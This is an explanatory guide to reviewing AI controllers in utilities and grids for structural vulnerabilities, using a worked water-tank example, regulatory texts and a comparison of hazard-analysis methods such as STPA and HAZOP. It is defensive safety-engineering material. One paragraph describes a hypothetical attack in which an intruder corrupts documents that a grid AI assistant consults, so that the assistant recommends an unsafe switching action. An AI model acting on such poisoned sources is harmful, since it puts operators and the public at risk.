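# Reviewing AI controllers in critical infrastructure for structural vulnerabilities before deployment

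## What an AI controller changes, and what a structural vulnerability is

Power grids, waterworks, railways and data networks depend on automatic control. Computers open valves, start pumps and trip switches, while a small number of people in control rooms watch over them. These computers, and the other devices that monitor and control physical processes, are called operational technology (OT). Most OT follows rules written by engineers. Some utilities and network companies are now giving part of the work to machine learning, software that derives its behaviour from data. An AI controller is a system with a learned component that issues commands to a physical process or network, or recommends them to an operator.

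Before a utility deploys an AI controller, someone has to judge whether the plant will still be safe with it. Testing the AI in isolation answers only part of that question, because a plant can fail from the way its parts interact even when every part works as specified. This problem is older than AI and is easiest to see in ordinary control systems.

### The control loop and the layers above it

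For a water tank that has to stay reasonably full, the process is the flow of water into and out of the tank. A sensor measures some property of the process, such as the water level. A controller compares the measurement with a target, called the setpoint, and works out a command. An actuator, here a pump motor, carries out the command and so changes the process, and the sensor measures again. This return of information from the process to the controller is called feedback, and it makes the system a closed loop. The 2023 guide to OT security from NIST, the US standards institute, contrasts the closed loop with an open loop, in which the equipment follows established settings, and with manual mode, in which people do all the controlling.

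One loop can also supply the setpoint for another, and plants arrange loops in layers. The bottom layer contains the field devices: sensors, valves and pumps. The next contains local controllers, usually small rugged computers called programmable logic controllers, each of which runs one machine or station. Above these, the supervisory system collects and displays readings from many stations and sends setpoints back down. It may collect data from each station only every 5 or 60 seconds (NIST's examples), so it works from slightly old readings in between. The top layer is the business network, which includes maintenance planning and office software.

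The human operator works at the supervisory layer, where a screen shows the state of the plant, and can change setpoints or take manual control.

A safety interlock is a simple protective function, separate from the main controller, that forces the process into a safe state whatever the controller commands. On a water tank, it might be a float switch that cuts power to the pumps before the tank overflows. Chemical plants and refineries use more elaborate interlocks with their own sensors, logic and actuators. Engineers traditionally kept this equipment physically separate so that a failure of the main control system could not disable it. NIST notes that some newer products let the two systems communicate or even combine them in one device. A reviewer should find out which arrangement a plant has, because a fault in a shared device could disable both the controller and its safeguard.

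### An example network

The calculations use an invented town. Its tank holds 3,000 m³ of usable water, including 900 m³ reserved for fighting fires. Residents use 500 m³ an hour on average and 800 m³ an hour at the peak, and the pumps can deliver up to 1,000 m³ an hour. Every 15 minutes, an AI controller at the supervisory layer sends a new pump-flow setpoint to a conventional local controller, which drives the pumps. One operator watches the system and can override the AI controller.

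At 07:00 the level sensor reports 2,000 m³ in the tank. A learned forecast puts demand for the next quarter of an hour at 700 m³ an hour. Electricity is expensive at breakfast time and the tank has water to spare, so the AI controller chooses a flow slightly below demand: 640 m³ an hour. The local controller receives that number, measures the actual flow through the pumps many times a minute, and speeds the motors up or slows them down until the two agree. The new volume follows from what goes in and what comes out:

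volume at 07:15 = 2,000 + (640 − 700) × 0.25 = 1,985 m³

At 07:15 the sensor reports 1,985 m³ and the AI controller starts on its next setpoint. The operator has looked at the screen once or twice and done nothing.

### Three degrees of authority

The same software could do this job with more or less authority. If it only gives advice, it displays "640" and the operator decides what to enter. If its commands need approval, it prepares the command and holds it until the operator presses a key. Under direct control, as in the example network, it sends the command at once and the operator can only step in afterwards. One way to recognize direct control is that the new setpoint takes effect even when the operator is busy with something else. With advice or approval, the old setpoint stays in force until the operator acts.

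In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) also draw the crucial line between systems that a person may override and systems that cannot proceed without a person's consent. They further divide direct control by whether anyone supervises it, and add a mode in which people set only the goals and limits. They argue for leaving people out altogether on grounds of speed, because some faults on an electricity grid need a response within milliseconds. A water tank allows more time, so a utility that gives an AI direct control of one does so by choice.

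These labels describe how a system is designed to be used, and actual use can move away from that over time. An operator who has approved four hundred sensible commands in a row may approve the next one without reading it, which in effect gives the AI direct control.

### How far AI has got

Forecasting is the best-documented use. ERCOT manages about 90% of the Texas electric load, and its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two forecasting tools. One predicts how much charge the grid's batteries will hold, and the other predicts the consumption of large flexible loads, which are customers that can change their demand at short notice. Both tools forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead, and update every hour. They average seven types of model and use an additional neural network for some extreme weather. Staff use the forecasts to analyse problems in the market.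 As ERCOT describes them, neither tool controls a power station.

The rest of ERCOT's programme is less advanced. ERCOT lists a detector for abnormal market prices among its current uses, but also describes the tool as still in development. It mentions faster real-time grid optimisation and language models that advise operators only as possibilities.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, sorts established and potential uses of AI by layer. The right-hand column of the table here adds an interpretation of how much authority each use implies.

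| Layer | AI uses that CISA lists | Authority implied |
|---|---|---|
| Field devices | Supplying data to train predictive models; spotting large deviations | None |
| Local controllers | Small pre-trained models for detecting anomalies, balancing loads and maintaining a safe state | Direct control in some cases |
| Supervisory systems | Early warnings of equipment trouble, maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators | Advice |
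| Business network | Language models and agents for office workflows; analysis of data from the plant | Advice, away from the process |

Here, an agent is software that uses AI to make decisions and start actions on its own. Language models and agents have moved closer to the control room than the bottom row suggests, but only as prototypes. Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* presents two from the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US government laboratory. One, eGridGPT, couples a language model to a simulated copy of the grid and makes recommendations. The other sorts through alarms, which can arrive at a thousand an hour, and proposes commands that need the operator's approval. It puts these as yes-or-no questions, such as whether to change the output of the power stations when frequency is falling. The slides show neither tool at work in a live control room.

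Kroposki's list of control-room functions the laboratory would like to see in future includes more automation, "especially in emergency condition", because operators most need help then. Sharma and Pursiainen come close to the opposite view, that trained systems are least dependable in a crisis that departs from past patterns. Both can be right, since operators may well need the most help in the situations for which the least training data exists. A reviewer should therefore be suspicious of any plan that widens an AI's authority in an emergency without evidence from emergencies.

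The extent of direct control is the hardest to establish. Learned controllers have run real equipment in field trials. CISA reports that some modern local controllers run small models, but it names no sites and gives no numbers, and it advises owners to limit active AI control that has no human in the loop. On this evidence, AI in infrastructure mostly forecasts and advises, and rarely controls equipment directly. The public record may understate direct control, though. Vendors now sell OT devices with AI built in, and CISA urges owners to demand details of that AI in their contracts, which suggests that some owners do not know what AI their devices contain. A forecast can also do harm, because it becomes part of the control loop once another program turns it into a setpoint, as happens with the demand forecast in the example network.

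### When every part works and the tank still runs low

A structural vulnerability is a weakness in how the parts of a system connect. It can lead to harm even when each part works as specified.

Suppose the level readings in the example network travel by radio to a gateway, a small computer that passes them to the control room. When the radio link drops, the gateway repeats the last reading it received so that the operator's screen does not go blank during brief interruptions. At 17:00 one day, the link drops while the tank holds 2,400 m³ and demand is at its peak of 800 m³ an hour. Electricity is expensive until late evening and the tank has plenty of water, so the AI controller sets the pumps to 300 m³ an hour.

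In the next 15 minutes the tank loses (800 − 300) × 0.25 = 125 m³. At 17:15 the gateway sends 2,400 again, and the AI controller sets 300 again. By 20:00, after twelve cycles, the tank has lost 1,500 m³ and stands at 900 m³, where the fire reserve begins. The screen still shows 2,400, and no alarm has sounded because the low-level alarm takes its reading from the same gateway.

Every part would pass inspection. The sensor measured correctly all evening. The AI controller followed its specification, which lets it draw the tank down in expensive hours as long as the reported volume stays above 1,200 m³, and the reported volume never changed. The pumps delivered the 300 m³ an hour that the setpoint called for, and the gateway worked as its manual describes. But the readings didn't include their age, so the controller couldn't detect that the reported volume was out of date.

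In this plant, the tank would still run low even if a technician replaced every part with a perfect copy. A sensor jammed at 2,400 would instead have been a component fault, which a technician could have found on a test bench and fixed by fitting a new sensor.

A cyberattack also differs from a structural vulnerability because it needs an attacker. Someone could drain the tank by forging the reading of 2,400, and better access controls might keep that person out, but here there is nobody to keep out. The two can still overlap, since an attacker who knew about the gateway could get the same result by jamming the radio, without forging anything.

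*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical scenario that falls on this border. An intruder corrupts a source of documents that a grid company's AI assistant consults. The assistant then recommends a switching action that looks plausible but is unsafe, and the operator, short of time, accepts it. The action may not directly compromise any component, but it can put stress on neighbouring systems while other tools keep using the same wrong information. This scenario begins with an attack, but the rest could happen in the same way if the document were merely out of date.

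A milder case from practice involves ordinary software. ERCOT traced most of its market pricing anomalies to erroneous data going into the program that dispatches power stations, and found that some errors could stay hidden for over six months. Some errors may have begun as faults in a component, but they lasted because the program used whatever data it received and the rules meant to catch bad data missed them.

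Sharma and Pursiainen go further and argue that the most consequential AI vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure arise less from outright malfunction than from design and interaction that fail to anticipate surprise. This ranking is a judgement, since their position paper has no count of incidents to support it. A reviewer doesn't need the ranking to justify examining design and interaction, because tests of single components are already routine and would have found nothing in the example network.

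Reviewers can look for such weaknesses in four families, and that one evening contains a little of each:

- **Interfaces**, where one part hands data or commands to another. The gateway passed on a number without saying how old it was.
- **Operator understanding**, which covers whether people can tell what the plant and the AI are doing in time to step in. The operator had a screen that showed a comfortable tank.
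- **Feedback loops.** The AI controller's commands no longer had any effect on the reading they depended on, so the loop had come open. In other plants two controllers can keep reacting to each other's corrections.
- **Shared dependencies.** The AI controller, the screen and the alarm all relied on one radio link, and what looked like three separate checks was really one.

### What a learned component adds

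A frozen reading can also make older automation run the pumps wrongly. Suppose a fixed rule started the pumps when the reading fell below 1,500 m³ and stopped them when it rose above 2,500 m³. If the reading stuck at 2,400 m³, the pumps would stay on or off, as they were when it froze. If they were off, the tank would empty faster than it did under the AI. But an engineer can work this out in a minute by reading the rule.

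A learned controller has no such sheet. Its response to a given level, hour and electricity price depends on numerical weights, often a great many, that training has adjusted. The practical way to find out what it does with a frozen reading is to feed it one. CISA warns that this opacity makes errors hard to diagnose and audits hard to carry out, and can lengthen recovery. Language models can also give different answers to the same question, because their makers usually build in some randomness. CISA says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

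The controller's behaviour also depends on the conditions in its training data. If engineers trained it on two years of records after removing every radio failure, a common way to clean data, its training did not prepare it for that evening. Changes in the town, such as a new brewery or a housing estate doubling in size, can also make the forecasts gradually get worse even though nobody has changed the software, a problem CISA calls model drift.

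The usual remedy for drift is to retrain the model, and CISA recommends regular updates. But an update can change how the controller behaves while its connections to the gateway, the pumps and the screen look the same, so a review of the old version may not hold for the new one. OT equipment often stays in service for 10 to 15 years, according to NIST. In that time, a model that its vendor retrains every quarter would go through 40 to 60 versions.

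## Deciding which systems need a review, and who carries it out

A utility does not have enough engineers to fully review every piece of software with a learned component, so it needs a quick way to decide which need a full review. This is easy once someone has made a complete list of such software.

### Listing the AI and everything that relies on it

The list starts with the AI components themselves: forecasting programs, controllers, alarm sorters, and models built into purchased equipment, even if nobody has switched them on. CISA advises owners to also include the components that rely on the AI, and these are harder to find. The reviewer traces each output to the people and programs that receive it, finds out what they do with it, and continues until the trail reaches a pump or valve, or a person who takes no action that affects the process. A demand forecast might feed the program that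 chooses setpoints, a monthly report, and a spreadsheet that a shift supervisor built to decide when a pump can come out of service. The spreadsheet won't appear in purchasing records, so the reviewer has to ask the people on shift.

For each component the reviewer then writes down its authority, the worst credible consequence of a wrong output, and how fast that consequence arrives.

Authority means what happens in practice, so a tool whose recommendations operators accept unread goes down as "direct control".

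It is easy to underestimate the worst credible consequence. CISA illustrates its advice on choosing AI with a fictional tool that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, and the only risk in the example is that staff replace equipment too early. It would be worse if the tool missed a failing generator after the company had cut back inspections, which it could do to meet the example's target of a 15% fall in maintenance costs. CISA meant the example to illustrate a business case, but a reviewer who listed early replacement as the worst consequence would misclassify the tool.

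At this stage the reviewer should also ignore safeguards, because the review has yet to establish whether they are independent. The European Union takes a different approach in its AI Act, which places extra duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a company deciding whether its infrastructure AI is high-risk should consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. That is reasonable if the backup is independent, but the low-level alarm in the example network was not.

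The time to harm runs from the wrong output to the damage, and the reviewer should start the clock in the worst state in which the plant normally operates. For the example network that is a tank at 1,200 m³, the lowest level to which the AI controller may draw it down. If the AI controller then sets the pumps to zero at peak demand, the water above the fire reserve lasts

(1,200 − 900) / 800 = 0.375 hours, or about 22 minutes

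and the whole tank is empty after an hour and a half. Two bad setpoints in a row are enough to use up water meant for firefighters. Had the reviewer started from a comfortable 2,400 m³, the same command would have taken nearly two hours to reach the reserve, and the operator would have seemed to have plenty of time.

### Setting the depth of the review

Components whose output never reaches the process need only an entry on the list. The table sorts the rest. "Serious" means injury, major damage or the loss of an essential service.

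| Worst credible consequence | Direct control | Advice or approval, harm within one shift | Advice or approval, harm takes longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Short review | Short review | List only |
| Serious | Full review | Full review | Short review if someone checks against independent information, otherwise full |

In a short review, a control engineer and an operator spend an hour or two tracing the output and confirming that somebody would catch an error. A full review involves the whole team and covers interfaces, operators, feedback loops, shared dependencies and testing. The one-shift threshold is a judgement, used in place of the time operators need to take over because nobody has measured that time when systems are sorted into short and full reviews. A utility whose control room is unstaffed at night should choose a longer threshold.

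Suppose the town has two AI features besides the ones that run its pumps: a program that forecasts pump wear, and a self-tuning function that came with the pump motors and that nobody has enabled. The list then looks like this.

| Component | Relies on its output | Authority | Worst credible consequence | Time to harm | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand forecast | AI controller | Direct, through the setpoint | Fire reserve used up, then dry taps | 22 minutes | Full, together with the AI controller |
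| AI controller | Local controller, pumps | Direct | The same | 22 minutes | Full |
| Pump-wear forecast | Maintenance planner | Advice | A pump fails at peak demand | Weeks | Short, because a technician also measures vibration every month |
| Self-tuning in the pump motors | Nothing yet | None while off | Pumps stop | Not applicable while off | List only |

The demand forecast and the AI controller get a single review because neither affects the tank on its own. The European Commission similarly assesses several AI systems as one when they jointly influence a decision, so that a company can't avoid the rules by splitting its product into pieces that look harmless.

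### Why an advisory tool can need a full review

A cautious utility might have the AI controller only display its setpoints for the operator to enter. The table still requires a full review, because the tank can reach its reserve in 22 minutes.

On the evening the gateway froze, the operator would have seen a recommendation of 300 m³ an hour beside a level of 2,400 m³. The two numbers were consistent. Typing the recommendation in by hand would have added a step without giving the operator any new information, since the operator and the AI controller were using the same stale reading.

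Workload makes this worse. The AI controller produces 96 setpoints a day. If an independent check of each takes five minutes, checking them all takes eight hours a day, or a third of each shift. Operators won't keep that up for long. Some advisory tools can also do harm by leaving out information. If an alarm sorter drops the one alarm that matters, the operator has no recommendation to question.

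The European Commission's draft similarly concludes that human involvement doesn't affect whether a use falls in the AI Act's high-risk class, so a provider can't take a system out of that class just by requiring a person to be involved. The Act exempts preparatory tasks, such as finding relevant documents, but the Commission doesn't count a task as preparatory if the system produces a specific recommendation about the case at hand.

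Treating advice this strictly has a drawback. A utility that faces a full review either way may go straight to direct control, which is usually the riskier choice. The review of an advisory tool should therefore go faster, since cheaper remedies are available. For example, a pressure gauge at the foot of the tank, with its own line to the control room, would give the operator a second way to judge the level. Under direct control, the same gauge would help only if the operator happened to look at it in time.

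### What should trigger a review

The obvious time to review an AI controller is when it is first installed. CISA suggests asking beforehand whether an established technology would do the job. A fixed rule that fills the tank when electricity is cheap might save much of the same money and need far less review.

An increase in a tool's authority is easier to miss, because changing a single setting can cause it. Suppose the approval screen has an option to accept commands automatically after 60 seconds. Once someone turns it on, a tool that needed the operator's consent can control the pumps without it whenever the operator doesn't respond in time.

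A component should also be assessed against the table again after a model update, even if the vendor calls the update routine, and whenever an existing output is put to a new use. If an engineer connects the demand forecast to the program that schedules chlorine dosing, the worst credible consequence changes even though the AI is the same.

The hardest trigger to notice is a change made by a vendor, who may switch on an AI feature in equipment that the utility bought years ago, perhaps through a software update. CISA recommends contracts that specify when AI features may be on or off and leave that control with the plant operator. It also notes that some built-in AI needs an internet connection. A new outgoing connection from a pump motor is therefore a reason to ask the vendor about it.

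### Using the gates that operators already have

Many industrial plants already hold changes at fixed points until someone approves them. A review works best when it uses these approval points, because staff know them and the people in charge of them can reject a change.

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's process-safety rule, 1910.119, requires two reviews at plants that hold more than set quantities of highly hazardous chemicals. The first is management of change. Before making a change, the company must consider in writing its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, the changes to operating procedures, how long it will last and who must authorise it. The second, the pre-startup safety review, comes later and applies to new plants and significant modifications. It confirms that the equipment matches its design, that adequate procedures exist and that staff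 have been trained.

An AI review fits fairly easily around these procedures. The entries from the list go into the change request and determine how deep the review goes. A full review finishes before anyone authorises the change. The pre-startup review then checks that the remedies are in place in the plant, for example that the second pressure gauge is connected and that operators know what it is for.

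IEC 61511, the international standard for safety interlocks in the process industries, calls for functional safety assessments at several stages of an interlock's life. The most relevant one here takes place after installation and validation, before the hazard is present. It covers the interlock, so the assessor might never look at an AI controller that does ordinary control work. The reviewer should ask the assessor to check any sensor, network or device that the controller shares with the interlock, and whether the controller could make the interlock act more often than the interlock's designers assumed.

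The US rule exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning a replacement that satisfies the design specification, from management of change. This exception works for a new valve of the same type but suits AI badly, because a retrained model can satisfy the same specification and still behave differently. A company should state in its own procedure that a new version of a model never counts as a replacement in kind.

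The rule's scope is also narrow. A waterworks may fall under it because it stores chlorine, but is unlikely to because of its pumps, and power grids and railways have other rules. A utility outside the rule's scope can still copy its approval gates. It needs only a form, a named person who can refuse approval, and a firm practice of leaving the AI switched off until that person signs.

### Who takes part

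The facts that made the example network dangerous were all available. The control engineer could have learned from the gateway's manual that it repeats old readings. The AI developer knew that the training data contained no radio failures. An operator who had worked nights knew that the link sometimes dropped. None of them had a reason to share this information with the others, so a review has to bring them together.

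The operator on the review team should be someone who currently works shifts, because a manager who last ran the plant ten years ago will describe the procedures rather than what people do. A safety engineer adds knowledge of the interlocks and of what happens when the process goes out of control. A security engineer knows the network paths, including any connection that lets a vendor change the software remotely.

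The review's chair needs independence more than technical brilliance. Someone whose bonus depends on the launch date will find it hard to extend a review in its last week. The chair should sit outside the project, report to someone other than the project manager, and be able to record an objection that the project can't delete. IEC 61511 similarly requires at least one senior, competent member of the assessment team to come from outside the project's design team. A small utility with a single control engineer could use a chair from a neighbouring utility and provide one in return.

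CISA's list of participants is broader and vaguer. It includes senior leadership, experts in OT, IT and AI, cybersecurity teams and any vendors needed for oversight, but no independent chair. CISA wants operators involved in decisions and in regular meetings about the AI's performance, but doesn't list them separately.

### What the vendor must disclose

A reviewer can't place a component in the table without knowing what it does. CISA recommends that owners obtain the following from vendors, by contract where possible:

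- a description of the AI features and an inventory of the software components in the product
- where the AI models run, and whether the product works without a continuous internet connection
- how the vendor uses and stores the plant's data
- a warning whenever the vendor finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action

This would not have exposed the problem in the example network. A reviewer looking for structural vulnerabilities also needs to know what the product does when an input is missing, old or out of range, which operating conditions the training data covered, and how much notice the vendor gives before it changes the model. Because these questions are about behaviour, a vendor can answer them without handing over its source code or model weights.

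European law entitles some buyers to help from their AI supplier. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, covers companies that turn someone else's AI into a high-risk system and so take on the legal duties of its provider. The original supplier must give these companies technical documentation, tell them about known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing. These duties don't apply if the supplier has clearly specified that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. A reviewer should check the contract for that restriction before relying on the supplier's help.

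Some vendors will refuse to answer the reviewer's questions. If they are worried about commercial secrecy, a confidentiality agreement may be enough, or an outside assessor can inspect the material and report only how the system behaves. If the vendor still refuses, the reviewer should record the worst case for any unknown property, so a feature that might be able to send commands is recorded as one that does.

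The utility can then switch the feature off and confirm that it stays off after a restart and an update. Or it can keep the feature, add a simple limit in the local controller that rejects dangerous setpoints, and test from outside how the product responds to frozen and missing readings. The results apply only to the version tested. If the vendor also keeps the right to change the model remotely without notice, they may stop being valid at any time, and the utility should not give that product direct control.

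### What official texts require

CISA's guidance is voluntary and has no legal force, but a utility can make parts of it binding by including them in a purchase contract. NERC, the reliability body for the North American grid, has a white paper on AI in system operations, which is also guidance and is mainly relevant to operators.

NIST's work is at an earlier stage. Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Concept Note*, announced a profile that will apply NIST's general framework for AI risk to critical infrastructure. They plan to cover older equipment, testing, predictable behaviour, fail-safe operation, and the information that passes along the supply chain. They also ask readers to point out gaps in practical guidance. One of their examples is similar to the town's AI controller. It is an optimisation system that degrades gracefully in adverse conditions and alerts its human supervisors. NIST does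 not appear to have published a draft of the profile since April.

Only the EU's AI Act creates legal duties aimed at AI controllers in critical infrastructure. Point 2 of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission interprets this as applying only if a member state has formally designated the operator as a critical entity, so a small town's waterworks may well not be covered.

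Whether the example AI controller is a "safety component" is hard to settle. The Commission's draft of May 2026 counts AI as one if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and excludes tools that only optimise cost or efficiency. The controller chooses pump flows to save electricity, so it would probably be excluded. The July amendments also exclude AI used solely for non-safety aspects of optimisation, but they add that a system qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety. The controller can drain the fire reserve in 22 minutes, so it arguably qualifies. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component*, the new paragraphs on optimisation don't apply until August 2028.

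The draft's examples, which the Commission also publishes on the AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure* page, show how much the directness of the harm matters. They classify an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network as high-risk, but not a program that forecasts imbalances on the electricity grid every 15 minutes. The stated reason is that the program has no direct link to the harm, although according to the same entry its errors can affect grid stability and lead to supply problems. A structural review looks for exactly these indirect links, so a utility should not treat "not high-risk" as a reason to skip one. The draft may still change, and even the final guidelines will not be binding, as the European Commission acknowledges in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026). Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

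For systems in the class, most of the duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops the AI and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Article 9 requires a risk-management process throughout the system's life. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, override it and stop it. Article 15 requires suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including resilience to errors that arise from interaction with people or other systems. This resilience requirement is the closest the Act comes to addressing structural vulnerability. Under Article 43, the provider of an infrastructure system in Annex III checks its own compliance, without an outside body.

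These duties start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. The European Parliament says the date was set so that standards and support measures would be ready first. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Act applies to systems already in use by then only if their design later changes significantly, though systems for public authorities have a separate rule. A private water company that installs its AI controller earlier in 2027 might retrain it for years without coming under the Act, if retraining doesn't count as a significant design change.

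None of these texts gives reviewers a procedure. CISA recommends an inventory but doesn't explain how to use it to decide how deeply to review each system. The AI Act requires a provider to identify risks but doesn't prescribe how to find those that arise from interactions between systems. A provider can also assess its product without visiting the plants that will use it. It could satisfy all four articles in good faith, and a utility could still connect the product to a gateway that repeats old readings.

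## Choosing a hazard-analysis method

A full review needs a systematic procedure for finding problems, which engineers call a hazard analysis. Without one, a team discussing the plant tends to find the problems its members have seen before. The main methods differ in where the analyst starts, and the starting point largely determines which weaknesses the analyst finds.

### A flaw to try them on

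Suppose the example network has a queueing flaw. When the radio link is busy, the gateway stores the level readings and sends them on in order. The queue is now so long that every reading reaches the control room half an hour late, and the AI controller works from a level two steps old.

It is an expensive hour, demand is at its peak of 800 m³ an hour, and the pumps have been off for 30 minutes. The AI controller receives a reading of 1,250 m³ and keeps the pumps off for another 15 minutes. If the tank really held 1,250 m³ this would be fine, because 1,050 m³ would remain at the end and the fire reserve is 900 m³. But the tank held 1,250 m³ half an hour ago:

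volume now = 1,250 − 800 × 0.5 = 850 m³

volume in 15 minutes = 850 − 800 × 0.25 = 650 m³

The next reading to arrive is 1,050 m³. That is below the 1,200 m³ at which the AI controller must stop drawing the tank down, so it runs the pumps at their full 1,000 m³ an hour. This is only 200 m³ an hour more than peak demand, so the fire reserve takes another 75 minutes to refill. Every reading was accurate when the sensor took it, and the controller responded correctly to each one.

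### Where each method starts

Checklists and what-if analysis are both quick, and both rely on experience. A checklist contains questions drawn from earlier incidents. In a what-if analysis, a team walks through the design and proposes mishaps, such as a power failure or the operator being out of the room. A team whose checklist includes "does every reading carry the time it was taken?" will find the problem of late readings in a minute, but a team that has never encountered a late reading may not think of it.

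Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with a list of components, the ways each can fail, and how each failure would affect the rest of the plant. A level sensor, for example, might read high, read low, stick or go dead. The method is thorough about hardware, but in *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems*, a review for the Finnish research centre VTT, Teikari (2014) points out that it offers no guidance on identifying the failure modes, so the list depends on what the analyst knows. An analyst listing failures would probably pass over a gateway that queues readings, because it is working as designed.

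A fault tree starts from a single unwanted event, and the analyst works down through the combinations of faults that could cause it. In an example of Teikari's, two pumps fill a tank, either pump is enough alone, and each can fail in four ways. The tank goes short only if both pumps fail, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of faults. If each fault had a one-in-a-thousand chance and all were independent, the chance of a shortage would be about

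16 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000016, or 16 in a million

Of the methods described here, fault trees are best suited to producing such a number. For the late reading, an analyst would put "fire reserve used up" at the top and soon reach "pumps off when needed". Below that, one analyst might continue to "the reading is old", while another might stop at "sensor fails".

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from how the plant is meant to run. It is the most commonly used method for analysing process hazards, according to Primatech's *Comparison of Process Hazard Analysis (PHA) Methods* (2017). A team combines each quantity in the design, such as a flow or a level, with guidewords such as "no", "more", "less" and "late", then works out what could cause each deviation and what would follow. "Level reading" combined with "late" describes the flaw exactly. But a team that applies the guidewords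 only to the water would get "level" and "less", and would still have to identify the late reading as a cause without a guideword to prompt it.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of Nancy Leveson's work at MIT in the early 2000s, starts with the losses to prevent and a diagram of who controls what. For each command, the team asks when it would be unsafe and then why a controller might give it anyway. For example, keeping the pumps off is unsafe when the tank is close to its fire reserve. The AI controller would keep them off if its data showed the tank fuller than it was. STPA teams routinely look for delayed feedback as a cause, so they would normally find the late reading.

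HAZOP and STPA do best here partly because the flaw concerns timing and control. A corroding valve would have favoured FMEA.

### Side-by-side comparisons

Japan's space agency had used fault trees to analyse an unmanned vehicle that carries cargo to the International Space Station. A joint team from the agency and MIT then applied STPA to the same vehicle. Teikari reports that the team identified every cause in the fault trees and some that were missing from them, including delayed commands and delayed feedback, such as late readings. The comparison was not neutral, because the STPA team worked after the fault-tree analysis and included Leveson, who invented STPA.

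In a Canadian master's thesis, Song applied STPA to a shutdown system at the Darlington nuclear plant that engineers had already analysed with FMEA. He found more hazards and causes, but none of the additions was particularly significant.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), whose members include power utilities, came closer to a proper test. Its members had complained that traditional methods worked less well than they wanted on digital controls. EPRI's analysts tried fault trees, FMEA, HAZOP, STPA and a few other methods on a real nuclear plant design that had already had an accident, and published a report in 2013. According to a tutorial by Leveson and colleagues that Teikari cites, the analysts didn't know about the accident, and only STPA led them to it.

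Two sets of slides about STPA, *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* and Thomas (2018), in *Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries*, also describe the test as blind. The system was a steam-driven pump that forces cooling water into the reactor. No component failed in the event Thomas describes. The STPA analysis identified a dangerous command, to open the turbine's governor valve further while the turbine was already running too fast. It then listed more than a dozen possible causes, including a signal that enables the controller too late.

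This is one event on one design, so it can't show how often each method succeeds. A long list of causes is also more likely to contain the real one, so a fair score would count the listed causes that proved irrelevant. EPRI's work also may not have been independent of the method's developers. Thomas, who wrote the *STPA Handbook* with Leveson, later cited it as independent research. But the attendance list in NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013), the transcript of a hearing where EPRI presented its results, includes John Thomas as one of EPRI's four representatives.

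The same US regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), later tested STPA with its own staff. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, 2021) describes seminars and workshops that 59 people attended. In the workshops, Thomas randomly assigned participants to groups of two to eight and gave them descriptions of two real nuclear systems. Both systems contained flaws that professional teams had overlooked and that had led to real events. Nobody told the participants this until they had handed in their results, but every group found real flaws.

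That is encouraging evidence that ordinary engineers can use the method, but weaker evidence that STPA beats the alternatives, since no parallel group analyzed the same systems with HAZOP or FMEA. The participants also had an easier task than the original designers, because they were asked only to look for flaws in one bounded system. They could also ask an expert about the method.

Thomas (2020) also compared four methods on a single pumped cooling system, but he says he selected the STPA results to show how the methods differ, so the comparison is a teaching example. Teikari (2014) wrote that one of STPA's weaknesses was that too few applications had been done without Leveson or her students. The comparisons here only partly address this weakness.

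### Google's experience

Google has used STPA on software at a large scale. *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, by Tim Falzone and Ben Treynor Sloss, published by the computing association USENIX, describes this work and shows how an incorrect reading can do damage even in software that doesn't control a physical plant.

Google gives its internal services quotas of computing resources. An automatic program compares each service's quota with its usage and reduces quotas that look too large. Nothing in the account suggests that this program used machine learning. In 2021 it received a usage figure for a critical service that was far too low, and it calculated a quota well below what the service needed. The system held the reduction for several weeks so that somebody could step in, but it notified nobody. When the reduction took effect, it caused a significant outage.

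Google's engineers had looked much more closely at the algorithm that adjusted quotas than at the path that carried usage figures to it. A town would make the same mistake if it tested its AI controller carefully but never looked at the gateway. The article uses the outage to explain STPA but doesn't say whether anyone had analysed the program beforehand, so the case doesn't count as a successful prediction.

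Google reports that analysing some of its most complex systems took engineer-weeks per analysis and found hundreds of scenarios that engineers could deal with before an outage occurred. It doesn't say how many of these scenarios would have caused an outage, or what the same engineers would have found in the same time with another method.

In Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Klein describes a program for putting road closures on Google Maps. His colleagues had approved the design, but nobody had built it yet. The program would compare each new file of closures with the previous one and apply the differences. In an hour and a half, Klein and the developers found about three gaps in the requirements. One was that the program treated the previous file as a record of what was on the map, which nobody had questioned. If an attempt to add a closure failed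 and the next file contained the same closure, the program would find no difference and never try again, so Maps would send drivers onto a road closed for a parade.

### AI systems, and AI as an assistant

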